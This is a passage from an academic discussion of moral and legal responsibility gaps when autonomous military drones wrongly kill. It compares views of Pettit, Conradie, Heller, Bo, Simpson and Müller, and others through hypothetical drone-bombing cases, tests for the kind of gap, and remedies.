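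Like Oimann, van de Poel and colleagues regard the problem as normative as well as practical, so knowing who did what may not solve it. Imagine that ten offices prepare a drone's missions. One supplies the maps, another updates the software, and so on. The army allows each office to make an error in 1 per cent of missions. If the errors are independent, the chance that a mission contains at least one is

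$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096,$$

or almost one in ten, which the army would never have approved. Investigators trace a bad strike to an outdated map. The map office had kept within its allowance, so it is not obvious that it did anything wrong, although everybody now knows what happened. If it was an officer's job to work out the combined risk, he is to blame. If it was nobody's job, one can plausibly say that the army organised the work badly, even though no single member did anything blameworthy.

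The philosophers Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer deny that such cases leave individuals blameless. They argue that if many people each contributed a little, it is fitting to hold each of them to account to a small degree. This is convincing if each contribution was slightly wrong, but less so for the ten offices, all of which did what the army had asked of them.

Oimann thinks that a gap caused by autonomy does not depend on how many people are involved, and Sparrow's argument does need only one commander and one drone. Oimann does not count the problem of many hands as a responsibility gap because she thinks the group remains responsible. That reason depends on whether an army or a committee can really be responsible, or whether calling it responsible is just a way of talking about its members.

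### A board that orders what its members oppose

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses what he calls the discursive dilemma to argue that a group can make a decision that does not belong to any of its members. For example, the rules of a three-member targeting board might allow the army to strike a building only if the answer to each of three questions is yes. The members vote on each question, and the majority decides.

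| Question | Operations officer | Lawyer | Analyst | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the building a military objective? | no | yes | yes | yes, 2 to 1 |
| Is the expected harm to civilians proportionate? | yes | no | yes | yes, 2 to 1 |
| Is the intelligence recent enough? | yes | yes | no | yes, 2 to 1 |
| So should the army strike? | no | no | no | yes |

Each member thinks one condition is not met, so each opposes the strike. But they object to different conditions, and the board orders the strike.

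If the analyst was right and families had since moved into the building, it is hard to say who is to blame for their deaths. The analyst had warned about this. The operations officer and the lawyer had accepted the intelligence but opposed the strike. Pettit concludes from such cases that one cannot hold any of the individuals responsible.

This is too quick, because every question passed by a single vote, so any member could have prevented the strike by changing one yes to a no. If the operations officer was careless about the age of the intelligence, opposing the strike for another reason does little to excuse him. If the three voted aloud in the same room, they could all see that they were about to order something none of them wanted, and should have said so. The case is hard only if each of them answered carefully and had no way of knowing the overall result, for example because a clerk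 collected their answers on separate forms.

A final vote on the strike itself would have stopped it by three votes to none, so this gap would be circumstantial. But the board would then have declared that all three conditions were met and still refused to act, and it could not have given its superiors a consistent reason. Pettit calls this a dilemma because a group sometimes has to choose between following the reasons it has adopted and following its members' conclusions. For a targeting board the choice seems easy, since an unexplained refusal is usually much less harmful than a strike that everyone on the board considers wrong.

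### Holding the collective responsible

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are "conversable" agents, roughly ones that others can reason with, and that such agents are fit to be held responsible for what they do. If that is right, it plausibly applies to armies too. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* rejects the idea that corporations can be responsible, arguing that it achieves nothing useful that couldn't be achieved without it and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

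In 2023, the philosopher Niël Conradie applied collective responsibility to autonomous military systems. He says that alleged gaps look impossible to close because people assume that only individuals can be responsible. In his view, an agent controls its conduct if the conduct comes from a mechanism that can recognise a good range of reasons, including moral ones, and adjust to at least some of them. This mechanism can consist of a military unit's procedures for gathering information, weighing objections and making decisions, so it need not be inside one person's head.

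Conradie borrows an example from Gunnar Björnsson to show that groups can have reasons of their own. Three men stand on a beach while ten children are drowning. Each man could save one child by himself. They could save all ten with a raft, but it takes two men to launch it. No man ought to save all ten by himself, because he can't, but the three together ought to.

A drone can be part of such a group without being a moral agent. Conradie compares the drone to a psychopath on a committee, who can reason but does not appreciate the force of moral reasons. The committee as a whole can still respond to moral reasons, and can do so partly through the psychopath's contributions.

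Conradie then distinguishes three ways of using the system:

- If a person directly controls the outcome, the system's autonomy makes no difference.
- If nobody oversees it, the case resembles that of a commander who releases attack dogs into an area and stops watching them. Whoever released the system is responsible for harm that was reasonably foreseeable.
- If it works as part of a unit that oversees it, the unit is responsible and may owe the victims restitution and a commitment to improve.

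Conradie expects most military systems to be of the last kind. The drone that bombs the surrendering column while patrolling alone seems closer to the dogs. But the commander of the dogs is to blame because releasing them was irresponsible, whereas the drone's commander may have had good test results and good reason to expect it to cause fewer wrongful deaths than pilots would. Conradie accepts that deploying a system without oversight is not always blameworthy, so this part of his argument does not close the gap in a hard case.

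Conradie also takes up the objection that collective blame is unfair to members. In his example, a unit's autonomous cruise missiles kill civilians, and protesters shout abuse at its members, whose families suffer as a result. He compares this to a murderer's family, who lose his income when he goes to prison. The families bear a burden, but nobody is blaming them. He also limits the blameworthy group to those who took part in the decision or were in a position to intervene, which excludes someone who resigned in protest and opposed the decision from outside.

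The comparison with the murderer explains why justified punishment can harm innocent people. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the murderer deserved his sentence, while in the purest cases of collective responsibility no member of the unit individually deserves punishment. Conradie also assumes for the sake of argument that collectives can be moral agents. If they can't, the unit can't be blamed as a group.

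### Responsibility as a fair share

Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, proposes that, for autonomous weapons, a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to him, much as a tax system assigns him a share of public costs. The usual approach is instead to work out what each person did and then decide how responsible he is. Smith takes the institutional idea from the political philosopher John Rawls and gives three arguments for it.

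Smith first argues that the usual approach can put an unfair burden on individuals. He imagines a drone that clears a room ahead of a team of soldiers, decides in a split second that someone inside is a fighter, and kills him. The drone relies on radar and laser measurements that its commander cannot easily interpret, and it acts faster than she could intervene. Smith also argues that institutions shape what soldiers are able to see and do, as when a team learns to rely on its drone's sensors, so one should judge the institutions before judging the soldiers. Finally, he argues that some things that matter in war, such as civilians' assurance that soldiers cannot abuse their power, depend on institutions and not only on the virtue of individuals.

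Smith then divides accountability into kinds, including criminal liability, civil liability, career damage and public disapproval. The manufacturer might have to compensate the victims while the commander loses a promotion. To find a fair division, one asks what rules people would choose if they did not know which position in the system they would hold. Someone who might be either a defence executive or a young lieutenant would not accept rules that protect the executive and hold only the lieutenant accountable.

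Smith gives an example of how one-sided present arrangements can be. Defence consultants use computer simulations to test tactics, and the results influence which weapons the army buys. The simulations he saw included no civilians. The consultants are too far from any strike for people to blame them in the usual way, yet they help determine what equipment the lieutenant will have when she has to protect civilians.

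This is a good argument for spreading duties and costs more widely, but a weaker one for assigning the blame that is missing in a hard case. People who didn't know their future position might well agree that manufacturers should pay compensation without fault. They would be much less likely to accept prison without fault, since they might be the ones imprisoned. Smith's method could therefore leave the criminal share of responsibility unassigned. He calls his account a supplement to individual responsibility, but if an institution tells the families that it has assigned responsibility for the deaths, they may reasonably think it has found someone at fault.

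### What blaming the group leaves open

Collective responsibility works best when the collective did something wrong. The army with the ten offices should have calculated the combined risk, so the families have a complaint against it whether or not they blame the map office. But when a hard case results from the drone's autonomy, the army may have tested the software, supervised its use and accepted the remaining risk for good reasons. It then seems to have the same excuse as the commander.

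Conradie could answer that if the drone belongs to the unit's decision-making mechanism, then the unit itself failed to recognise the surrender and bears the blame that a soldier would have borne. But this makes the drone something like the unit's eyes, and people do not usually blame someone whose normally reliable eyes deceive her. A critic could say that the unit should have used pilots instead. That is a criticism of the decision to deploy the drone, and in a hard case that decision was justified.

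Even if the army is blameworthy, no individual has replaced the soldier as the person to blame for the killing. Oimann takes the disputed gap to be a lack of individual moral responsibility for the outcome, so it stays open. How much this matters depends on what people want from blame. An army can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, but it cannot feel guilty, at least not in the way a pilot can.

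Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, denies that there is a distinct gap left to explain. The argument is that the AI responsibility gap comes down either to the problem of many hands or to collective agency, depending on what kind of agent one takes AI to be. The summary in Llorca Albareda (2024) distinguishes three possibilities:

| What AI systems are | What the gap comes down to |
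|---|---|
| moral agents that can be responsible | responsible collective agency |
| moral agents that cannot be responsible | many hands |
| neither moral agents nor responsible | many hands |

On this view, AI still gives people new things to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria used in training algorithms, and AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies.

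The reduction is plausible for most real weapons, which have thousands of people behind them. It is harder to accept in an imaginary case where one woman designs a drone, trains and tests it with great care, and launches it herself for a good reason. The drone misjudges a surrender that any soldier would have recognised, and kills the people surrendering. No other person or group is involved. The options are to blame her and explain what she did wrong, to accept a responsibility gap, or to call the deaths an accident. Whichever is right, the difficulty does not come from the number of people involved.

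### Being responsible and holding responsible

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) think that the debate about gaps has made little progress because it repeats an older dispute about what makes someone responsible. On what they call the response-independent view, we may hold a person responsible only because she already is, due to factors such as her control and knowledge. On the response-dependent view, which goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, our practices of holding one another responsible, including reactions like resentment and indignation, make people responsible.

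The response-independent view easily explains why blaming toddlers would be wrong even if most people did it, because toddlers lack the necessary abilities. The response-dependent view cannot use abilities as its basic explanation, so its defenders usually say that a reaction must be fitting, not merely common.

Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by which view they seem to hold and whether they believe in a responsibility gap:

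| | There is a gap | There is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible comes first | Sparrow, Roff | Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Holding responsible comes first | nobody found | Tigard, Coeckelbergh |

The classification relies on each writer's wording. Writers who base responsibility on abilities such as control count as response-independent, and those who describe it as a changing social practice count as response-dependent. This evidence is sometimes thin. For example, Himmelreich counts as response-independent partly because he writes that if an agent is responsible, others are justified in holding her responsible. A follower of Strawson could agree with that sentence, because the dispute is about whether being responsible explains why holding someone responsible is justified, or the reverse.

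They consider the missing combination highly improbable, because people who see responsibility as a flexible practice tend to regard a gap as a practical challenge. But the position seems coherent. A society could insist on blaming someone whenever a surrendering person is killed by mistake, and also have firm standards of fairness that rule out blaming anyone when a drone made the mistake. Two parts of the same practice would then produce the gap. This would also fit Da Silva's description of a mismatch between the responsibility we want to assign and what we can assign.

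Psychological studies have found that people are inclined to blame robots. Oimann and Tollon think this is most awkward for authors like Tigard, because if our reactions determine who is responsible, they have to take seriously the idea that robots are sometimes responsible. They could reply that blaming a robot is not fitting, but they would have to explain why. The obvious explanation is that robots lack certain abilities, which is what their opponents say.

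The dispute also affects what it means to call a gap conceptual. If being responsible comes first, a conceptual gap is a fact about the strike, because nobody had the control and knowledge that blame requires. The gap would exist even if people stopped minding it. If holding responsible comes first, the gap depends on what people currently accept as a fitting response. They might come to accept that an explanation, an apology and compensation from the army are all anyone could fittingly demand after a drone's mistake. The gap would then close without any change to the drone, its supervisor or the records. It would still have been conceptual, because better oversight and organisation could not have closed it, but it would not have been permanent.

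Oimann and Tollon take no position on whether responsibility gaps exist, but they conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. That conclusion doesn't follow if whether someone is responsible is independent of how we think about responsibility. A pilot who bombed the column with white flags in plain view could have met all the conditions for blame. The drone that replaces him cannot meet them, so the technology has removed a person who could have been to blame.

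## Tests for telling the two kinds of gap apart

When the drone in the example bombs a surrendering column, there may be nobody to blame the way people would have blamed a pilot. Whether better practice could have changed this depends on details the example leaves out, such as who was watching the drone and what its engineers knew. Philosophers and lawyers have at least five tests for a gap but rarely compare them, and two people who apply different tests to the same bombing can reach opposite conclusions.

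### Four versions of one bombing

In each of these versions, the drone's cameras show soldiers waving white flags, and a competent soldier who saw them would recognise the surrender.

- A, the hurried supervisor: A supervisor could have called off the strike, but he had four seconds and no image of the column. He did his best, and the officers who designed the procedure had no reason to expect this problem.
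- B, the lost records: A technician carelessly loaded an outdated version of the recognition software. The maintenance logs have disappeared, so investigators cannot find out who it was.
- C, the unforeseen behaviour: The drone's software keeps learning from its patrols. Engineers retested it every week, including with surrendering troops, and it always passed. But it had learned to associate a certain arrangement of parked lorries with an ambush, and the column had parked that way. Enemy jamming prevented anyone from watching the drone. The commander knew about the jamming, and had good evidence that drones would wrongly kill fewer people than pilots would.
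- D, the accountable officer: Everything is as in C, except that the ministry had formally made the commander answerable for whatever the drone did.

### Improving the practice

Liu treats a problem as conceptual if changes in practice leave it unchanged. To adapt this into a test for the distinction used here, one imagines the same bombing with better oversight, information, records and organisation, but with the drone still choosing and attacking targets by itself. If the gap disappears, it was circumstantial.

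The gaps in the cases of the hurried supervisor and the careless technician are both circumstantial, because different circumstances would have prevented the harm or allowed someone to be held responsible for it. With thirty seconds and a clear image, the supervisor would either have stopped the strike, so that there were no deaths to answer for, or have let it go ahead and been to blame. If the army had kept a second copy of the maintenance logs, investigators would have found the technician.

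No such improvement is obvious when the drone has learned something that nobody could foresee. Formally appointing an accountable officer is an attempt at one, but it gives the families an explanation rather than a culprit.

Hindsight makes this test easy to misuse. Once investigators know about the parked lorries, they can name the trial that would have revealed the error. If adding that trial counts as an improvement, almost every machine error leaves only a circumstantial gap. A fairer rule allows only improvements that one can describe without knowing which error the drone will make. More time and a clear image help a supervisor catch all sorts of errors, whereas a trial with lorries in one arrangement helps with a single error that nobody would think of before seeing it. The army could also run twice as many trials of every kind, which would make bombings like this one rarer but probably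 not impossible.

The result also depends on the jamming. If engineers could build a radio link that resisted it, a supervisor with a clear image might have stopped the strike, and the gap would be circumstantial. A conceptual gap therefore requires a drone that acts where nobody can watch it, or faster than anybody can react. Such a case is plausible, because an army has most to gain from autonomy in those conditions. But anyone who claims to have found a conceptual gap should be able to explain why nobody could have supervised the machine.

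### Supposing full knowledge

Van de Poel and colleagues argued that the problem of many hands can remain even when it is fully known who did what. One can test for this by imagining that investigators have a full and truthful record of every cause, belief and decision that led to a bombing, and asking whether they could then blame anyone. If they could, the gap existed only because information was missing.

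With such a record, the investigators would identify the technician who loaded the wrong software. In the other three versions, the record would only show that everyone's excuse was valid.

Not all three of those gaps are conceptual. The hurried supervisor has an excuse no matter how much the investigators know, but a better screen would have closed the gap. An army that relied on this test alone might decide that it could do nothing, and give the next supervisor the same four seconds.

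The test is useful only if the investigators gain the knowledge afterwards and the participants remain as ignorant as they were. Almost any gap disappears if the participants know everything in advance. If the commander had known before the mission how the drone would react to the lorries, she would have kept it on the ground or been to blame for launching it.

### Looking for fault

Another test uses the distinction between easy and hard cases. An investigator compares what each contributor to the bombing did with what a careful person in that position would have done. If somebody acted with intent, recklessness or negligence, the case is easy. The lost-records version is easy in this sense, although nobody can name the culprit. The other three are hard because their descriptions rule out fault.

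Real cases come without such descriptions, and investigators can stop looking too soon. The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue that few if any civilian deaths from US drone strikes result from honest mistakes that morally excuse people. They argue that practices within the US military distort what its members know, and that these killings often reflect a relative disregard for civilians' safety. They think this disregard justifies blaming the military as an institution and, for certain actions, individuals.

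If they are right, people can sincerely believe that a target is legitimate and still be at fault for not caring enough whether it is. The officers who gave the supervisor four seconds and no image may be at fault in the same way. They may have had no reason to expect this particular problem, but perhaps they never asked what he would need to recognise a surrender. If an investigator found that they hadn't cared, it would be easy to hold them responsible after all.

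Even a thorough search for fault cannot tell the two kinds of gap apart, because it finds no culprit in either the hurried-supervisor version or the unforeseen-behaviour version. The difference is that a better screen would have helped only in the hurried-supervisor version.

### A soldier in the drone's place

Patrick Taylor Smith argued in 2019 that deaths for which nobody is accountable are already routine in war. A human soldier, like an autonomous weapon, may act in ways that a commander did not order and could not have anticipated. This suggests a test in which we imagine a soldier in the weapon's place. If nobody would be responsible in that case either, the weapon did not create the gap.

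The answer depends on what the imaginary soldier can see. If he replaces the drone but has only the supervisor's four seconds and no image, he has the same excuse as the supervisor. If he has the drone's camera view, he sees the white flags and is to blame for ignoring them. The second comparison is fairer because he is taking over the drone's task, not the supervisor's. On that basis, the gaps in the hurried-supervisor, unforeseen-behaviour and accountable-officer versions are new. The gap in the lost-records version is not new, because an army can also lose the records that would expose a careless pilot or mechanic.

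However, a new gap is not necessarily conceptual. The hurried supervisor's gap is new because the army used a drone instead of a pilot, but a better screen would close it. The test can show that a gap would not exist without the machine, but not whether the army could close the gap while keeping the machine.

### Heller and Bo on mistakes in targeting

Two scholars of international criminal law have made the fullest legal use of this comparison, in an exchange with each other. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) defends autonomous weapons against the objection that they leave nobody accountable. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must prove a prohibited act and a mental element, meaning what the accused intended or was aware of. Heller concedes that an autonomous weapon will sometimes perform such an act in a way no human expected,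 and that nobody will then be criminally responsible.

He replies that the law treats soldiers in the same way. Unless a soldier acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, he has not committed a war crime, however terrible the result. Heller gives several examples:

- A soldier attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he takes it for an enemy tank.
- A drone operator kills mourners at a funeral because he takes them for Taliban fighters.
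- A soldier kills a small child because he takes the child's stuffed animal for a grenade.

If these beliefs are sincere, none of the three is guilty of a war crime, even if the beliefs are grossly negligent. Heller therefore thinks what matters is whether autonomous weapons will make such errors more often than soldiers do.

Heller extends the argument to command responsibility, which requires a crime by a subordinate, though prosecutors may be able to convict the superior without knowing which subordinate committed it. In the case of Naser Orić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need only show that the culprits belonged to a unit or group under the superior's control. If the unknown technician had sabotaged the drone on purpose, a superior who should have known about it might therefore still be convicted despite the lost logs. Heller finds only one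 narrow gap in command responsibility that is specific to autonomous weapons. It occurs when the culprit is unknown and belongs to a group outside any military or civilian chain of command.

Heller also thinks that having many people involved can make it easier to hold someone responsible. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it had no idea it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it knew. A court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

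In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) accepts that the law already leaves no one accountable for many deaths in war, but denies that this is inevitable. She suspects that people often use the word "mistake" to hide systemic failures. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent. The specialist who estimated the casualties thinks the commander forced him to be unrealistic, while the commander thinks she acted on good information. Software adds more people and decisions to this process.

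Bo also denies that one can cleanly compare human errors with machine errors, because armies mostly use people and software together. Engineers' choices about data shape what the software recommends, and its recommendations shape what officers decide. In the hurried-supervisor version, the drone misclassified the column, the supervisor failed to stop it, and the procedure gave him no chance to. Counting the result as either a human error or a machine error would be artificial. Bo adds that there are few statistics on human targeting errors, and no agreement on how many errors an autonomous weapon should be allowed to make.

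Heller treats recklessness as sufficient for the mental element, but Bo, who like Zamani cites the *Katanga* case, says that war crimes concerning the conduct of hostilities require direct intent. On her reading, a commander who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk with a drone might escape conviction, so the existing gap is wider than Heller's argument implies.

Bo expects the law to move towards standards based on knowledge and risk. If people mainly supervise AI systems, attacks that harm civilians will result mostly from their failure to intervene, and courts will have to ask which dangers they could foresee and understand. She adds that it is unclear whether an attack caused by a software failure counts as the user's act, and that opaque software may make it impossible to prove what caused the attack. A standard based on risk would cover reckless commanders, but not the commander in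 the unforeseen-behaviour version, who could not foresee the error and had good reason to accept the general risk.

In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller insists that the comparison is empirical. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and the state has to prove this. He answers the complaint about missing statistics by pointing to psychological studies of decision-making under stress and extensive figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. Bo doubts that trials can predict how a weapon will perform in new circumstances. Heller thinks this is at least as true of soldiers, because no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death.

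Bo and Heller also disagree about surrender. Bo notes that many states acknowledge how hard it is to train a system to recognise surrender. She argues that telling legitimate targets from protected people requires judging the context as well as classifying objects. Heller replies that the law relies on visible signs. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag, and a machine might learn to recognise that. This is plausible for a white flag in plain view, but less so for a wounded man who cannot raise his arms.

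Bo's point about teams is a good reason not to compare drones with soldiers in isolation. But it does not rule out comparing the number of wrongful deaths caused by a unit that uses drones and one that doesn't. The conditions would have to match, as the Patriot figures showed. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes the same point about a rifle, which may jam more often in a swamp than in a forest.

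The exchange concerns criminal liability, and its result does not carry over to blame. A pilot who carelessly misread the white flags would not be a war criminal, but people could still blame him, and there may be nobody to blame in the same way for the drone's mistake. The gap in criminal law also shows that an old gap can be hard to repair. As long as the law requires a mental element that careless people lack, better supervision or records will not turn their mistakes into crimes.

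### Bridges, medicines and attack dogs

One can also replace the drone with something nobody would mistake for a soldier. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, start with a bridge. Engineers must build it to a required standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. An official checks that they have done so, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry across a bridge with a five-ton limit, or the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, it is clear who is to blame for the collapse. But if the bridge falls after a once-in-300-years rainstorm, and protecting it against such a storm would have wasted resources, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

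They use a malaria drug to show that someone can be responsible without being to blame. Suppose the drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, and a patient named Andy has them. The company is responsible because it sells a product it knows can do harm, and it may owe him compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug stays within the limit. The accountable officer is in a similar position if she has to answer for the drone even though she did nothing wrong.

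In the same way, Simpson and Müller argue, it could be permissible to use a robot that wrongly attacks, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Nobody would be to blame for those deaths, and they call this a "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". They reject the gap that Sparrow describes. They accept that nobody was fully responsible when two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain in 1993, if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they argue that an army that arms a child is negligent and responsible for the consequences, like someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets him drive off alone. They think the same is true of an army that deploys a machine with a child's degree of autonomy. Their own gap arises with simpler machines, whose goals programmers have fixed. The drone that misread the parked lorries seems to be one of these, because it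 learned a new sign of danger but not a new goal.

It might still be unfair to expose people to this risk for the benefit of others. Simpson and Müller discuss this objection using an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 40. Lenman compares two policies, E and F, and Simpson and Müller add two more, G and H.

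| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | none for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but seems wrong, because it makes a million people worse off to protect the rest. Simpson and Müller think that robots can be like policy G, because the soldiers who stay at home face no risk and the enemy's non-combatants face less than they would from human troops. Policy H would be fairer, but it is not available. They therefore say that such robots may be used only if the risk to non-combatants is both lower than it would be with an all-human force and as low as is technologically feasible.

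The unforeseen behaviour could turn policy G into something like policy F. Suppose that pilots would wrongly bomb 20 of 10,000 surrendering columns and drones only 10, all of them among the 100 columns that happen to park in the dangerous arrangement. With drones, the average risk falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, but the risk to those 100 columns rises from 0.2 to 10 per cent. This may be fair as long as nobody knows about the lorries, because every column then has the same reason to prefer drones. Once the army finds out, it can no longer justify the risk to the columns that park that way.

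A single bombing is also weak evidence of whether the drone meets the required standard, just as Andy's hallucinations are weak evidence about the drug. Suppose the army permits one error in 1,000 surrenders, and the drone has bombed one of the 100 surrendering columns it has encountered. The chance of exactly one error would be about 9 per cent if the drone met the standard, and about 37 per cent if it were ten times as dangerous as permitted. An army could therefore dismiss several bombings as permissible malfunctions before it had enough data to show that the drone failed the standard.

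In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) compares AI systems with animals that people use as instruments, such as police dogs. A trainer has to prepare the dog for its job, make sure its handler can control it, and tell the handler about the risks. The handler has to protect bystanders and avoid uses that are too dangerous. People who neglect such duties are responsible if something goes wrong. Köhler argues that engineers should meet even stricter standards because they have more control over an AI system than a trainer has over a dog.

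If nobody can predict what an armed robot will do, he considers deploying it reckless. If its makers have tested it well but cannot rule out harm, the robot is like a reliable attack dog that may still bite the wrong person. Users who knowingly take that risk are often responsible for the harm, depending on how large the risk was and how bad the outcome is. But if the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, he considers the harm an accident and rejects the term "responsibility gap".

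Some people would say that arming software that keeps learning is reckless in itself. The weekly tests are an adequate reply only if the drone could not change much between them. In the hurried-supervisor version, the comparison with a dog handler is also less favourable to the army than the other comparisons, because a handler who cannot see what his dog is attacking does not have reasonable control over it, and someone should have noticed that he lacked it.

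Some philosophers see animals as more than instruments. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, John Sullins regards a guide dog as morally praiseworthy in itself, along with its breeder, trainer and user. If a dog can deserve praise, perhaps it can also deserve blame, and some of the responsibility for an attack might belong to the dog or, by analogy, the drone. But blaming the drone would not help the families much, because it would give them neither an explanation nor an apology.

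### What the tests say about each version

The table shows the results of the five tests for each of the four versions. In the fourth row, "new" means the gap would not exist if a soldier had taken the drone's place.

| Test | A: hurried supervisor | B: lost records | C: unforeseen behaviour | D: accountable officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve practice but keep the autonomy | gap closes | gap closes | gap remains if nobody could have supervised | as C |
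| Suppose full knowledge | gap remains | gap closes | gap remains | gap remains |
| Look for fault | none | a careless technician | none | none |
| Replace with a soldier | new for blame, old in criminal law | old | new for blame, old in criminal law | as A and C |
| Replace with an instrument or animal | someone failed to ensure control, unless excused | ordinary negligence | accident | accident, but compensation may be due |

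The full-knowledge, fault and soldier tests each give the same result for the hurried supervisor and the unforeseen behaviour, so they can't distinguish a gap that a better screen would close from one that it wouldn't. The comparison with instruments does distinguish the two cases, but only because the duty to control an instrument includes providing a usable screen.

The tests also measure different things, so two people can disagree about whether the accountable officer closes the gap and both be right. One may mean that the families now have someone to question, and the other that they still have nobody to blame.

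### Accident or gap

The main disagreement is about the unforeseen behaviour. Simpson and Müller call it a gap in blameworthiness and Köhler calls it an accident, but both sides agree that nobody is to blame and that the army may have been right to send the drone. So the disagreement is partly about words.

Whether the drone's error leaves a responsibility gap depends on whether it is more like a flood or a soldier's misjudgement. Nobody would be to blame for an extraordinary flood, whatever stood in the bridge's place, so no responsibility seems to be missing. A soldier who bombed people waving white flags would be to blame, so the drone's bombing is a responsibility gap on Himmelreich's definition. Köhler argues that whether the instrument is a minimal agent makes no difference to anyone's responsibility. If there is a 5 per cent chance of harming a bystander, it doesn't matter whether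 the risk comes from a dog or from a machine that works by chance.

This argument is convincing about the user's responsibility, but it does not show that victims lose nothing when a machine replaces a person they could have blamed. Suppose a well-trained police dog mauls a man who has his hands up, although its handler did everything right. People may well accept that this was an accident, but they would expect more from the police than if lightning had struck him, because the police chose to give the dog an officer's job.

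Even if the bombing was an accident, somebody still has to answer for it. Simpson and Müller allow that the drug company may owe compensation without being to blame, and Kiener's lorry driver owes the parents an answer even though he drove carefully. The soldiers' families can likewise demand an explanation from the army. It is still disputed whether the deaths also call for blame, and none of the five tests can settle that. The tests can show that nobody is to blame and what would have had to be different for someone to be, but not whether the absence of a culprit is a moral problem.

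A weapon's behaviour also doesn't stay unforeseen for long. Heller points out that an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance. Once investigators know what the drone does when it sees lorries parked in that arrangement, a commander who sends it out unchanged is taking a known risk, and she may well be to blame if it bombs another surrendering column.

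## Which remedies fit which kind of gap

After a drone has bombed a column of surrendering soldiers, the army can improve its software and records, name somebody who will answer for the next error, or compensate the families of the dead. Lawmakers can broaden the law, and states can agree to ban the weapon. Some of these measures give a person the knowledge and control that blame requires. Others leave everyone blameless but give the families a substitute for a culprit, such as compensation. People describe both kinds as closing the gap, though the families may see a large difference between them.

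### Explanations, records and human control

Engineers can make a drone's software easier to understand in two ways. They can add a tool that explains an opaque network's outputs, for example by highlighting the part of an image that most influenced the result. Or they can build the software from a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. An explanation tool only approximates the network, so it can give a false reason for an output. A readable model avoids that problem, but it may be worse at recognising targets in a complicated scene.

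How much this helps depends on who gets the explanation and when. In the version of the bombing with the parked lorries, engineers who could see that the software associated lorries with ambushes would have corrected it or been to blame for not doing so. The gap would then have been circumstantial. But a network can contain a vast number of associations, and the engineers would also have had to realise that this one was dangerous. An explanation that reaches only the investigators faces Oimann's objection that tracing causes does not settle blame.

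Better records can reveal who was at fault, but only if someone was. They may also make people more careful, since a technician who knows his name is in the log has a reason to check the version number.

Human control is the most ambitious of these remedies. An army can give the person who approves or stops strikes enough time and information to be more than a scapegoat, and it can limit where, when and against what the drone may act. These limits help the commander predict what the drone will encounter. A commander who confines it for two hours to a stretch of desert she has just surveyed knows far more about the risk than one who lets it roam a province for a week.

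Tighter limits make hard cases rarer, but an error could still leave nobody to blame. Requiring human approval for each strike would close even a conceptual gap, because it would remove the autonomy that causes the gap. But the drone then couldn't attack where the enemy jams the radio link.

### Accepting the blame in advance

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high military or civilian rank could volunteer to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The volunteer would commit before anyone knows what the weapon will do. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne (2025) explains that the commitment has to come first because, once the machine is in use, its makers can truthfully claim they had no say in its particular decisions. He expects companies to put safety first, or severely limit their use of AI, only if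 they publicly accept real consequences for bad outcomes.

An officer who volunteers to be held accountable has less to complain about than one whom a ministry simply declares accountable, but consent does not make him a wrongdoer. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but she has not defaulted herself. Similarly, a general who accepts responsibility in advance owes the families what he promised, but he did not make the misjudgement that killed the soldiers. According to *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), Kiener thinks that people can voluntarily take on only the duty to give reasons, because other forms of responsibility involve fault, which nobody can accept at will.

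Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a similar commitment, which they call a moral gambit. They would allow an autonomous weapon only if the people who design, develop and deploy it knowingly accept responsibility beforehand for effects they cannot predict. Each must accept it as an individual, not as the holder of a post. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, lists the institutions this requires. The army needs software that people can interpret and decision-makers who understand it. It also has to weigh risks against benefits before each use, audit the system, and have a procedure for redress after mistakes.

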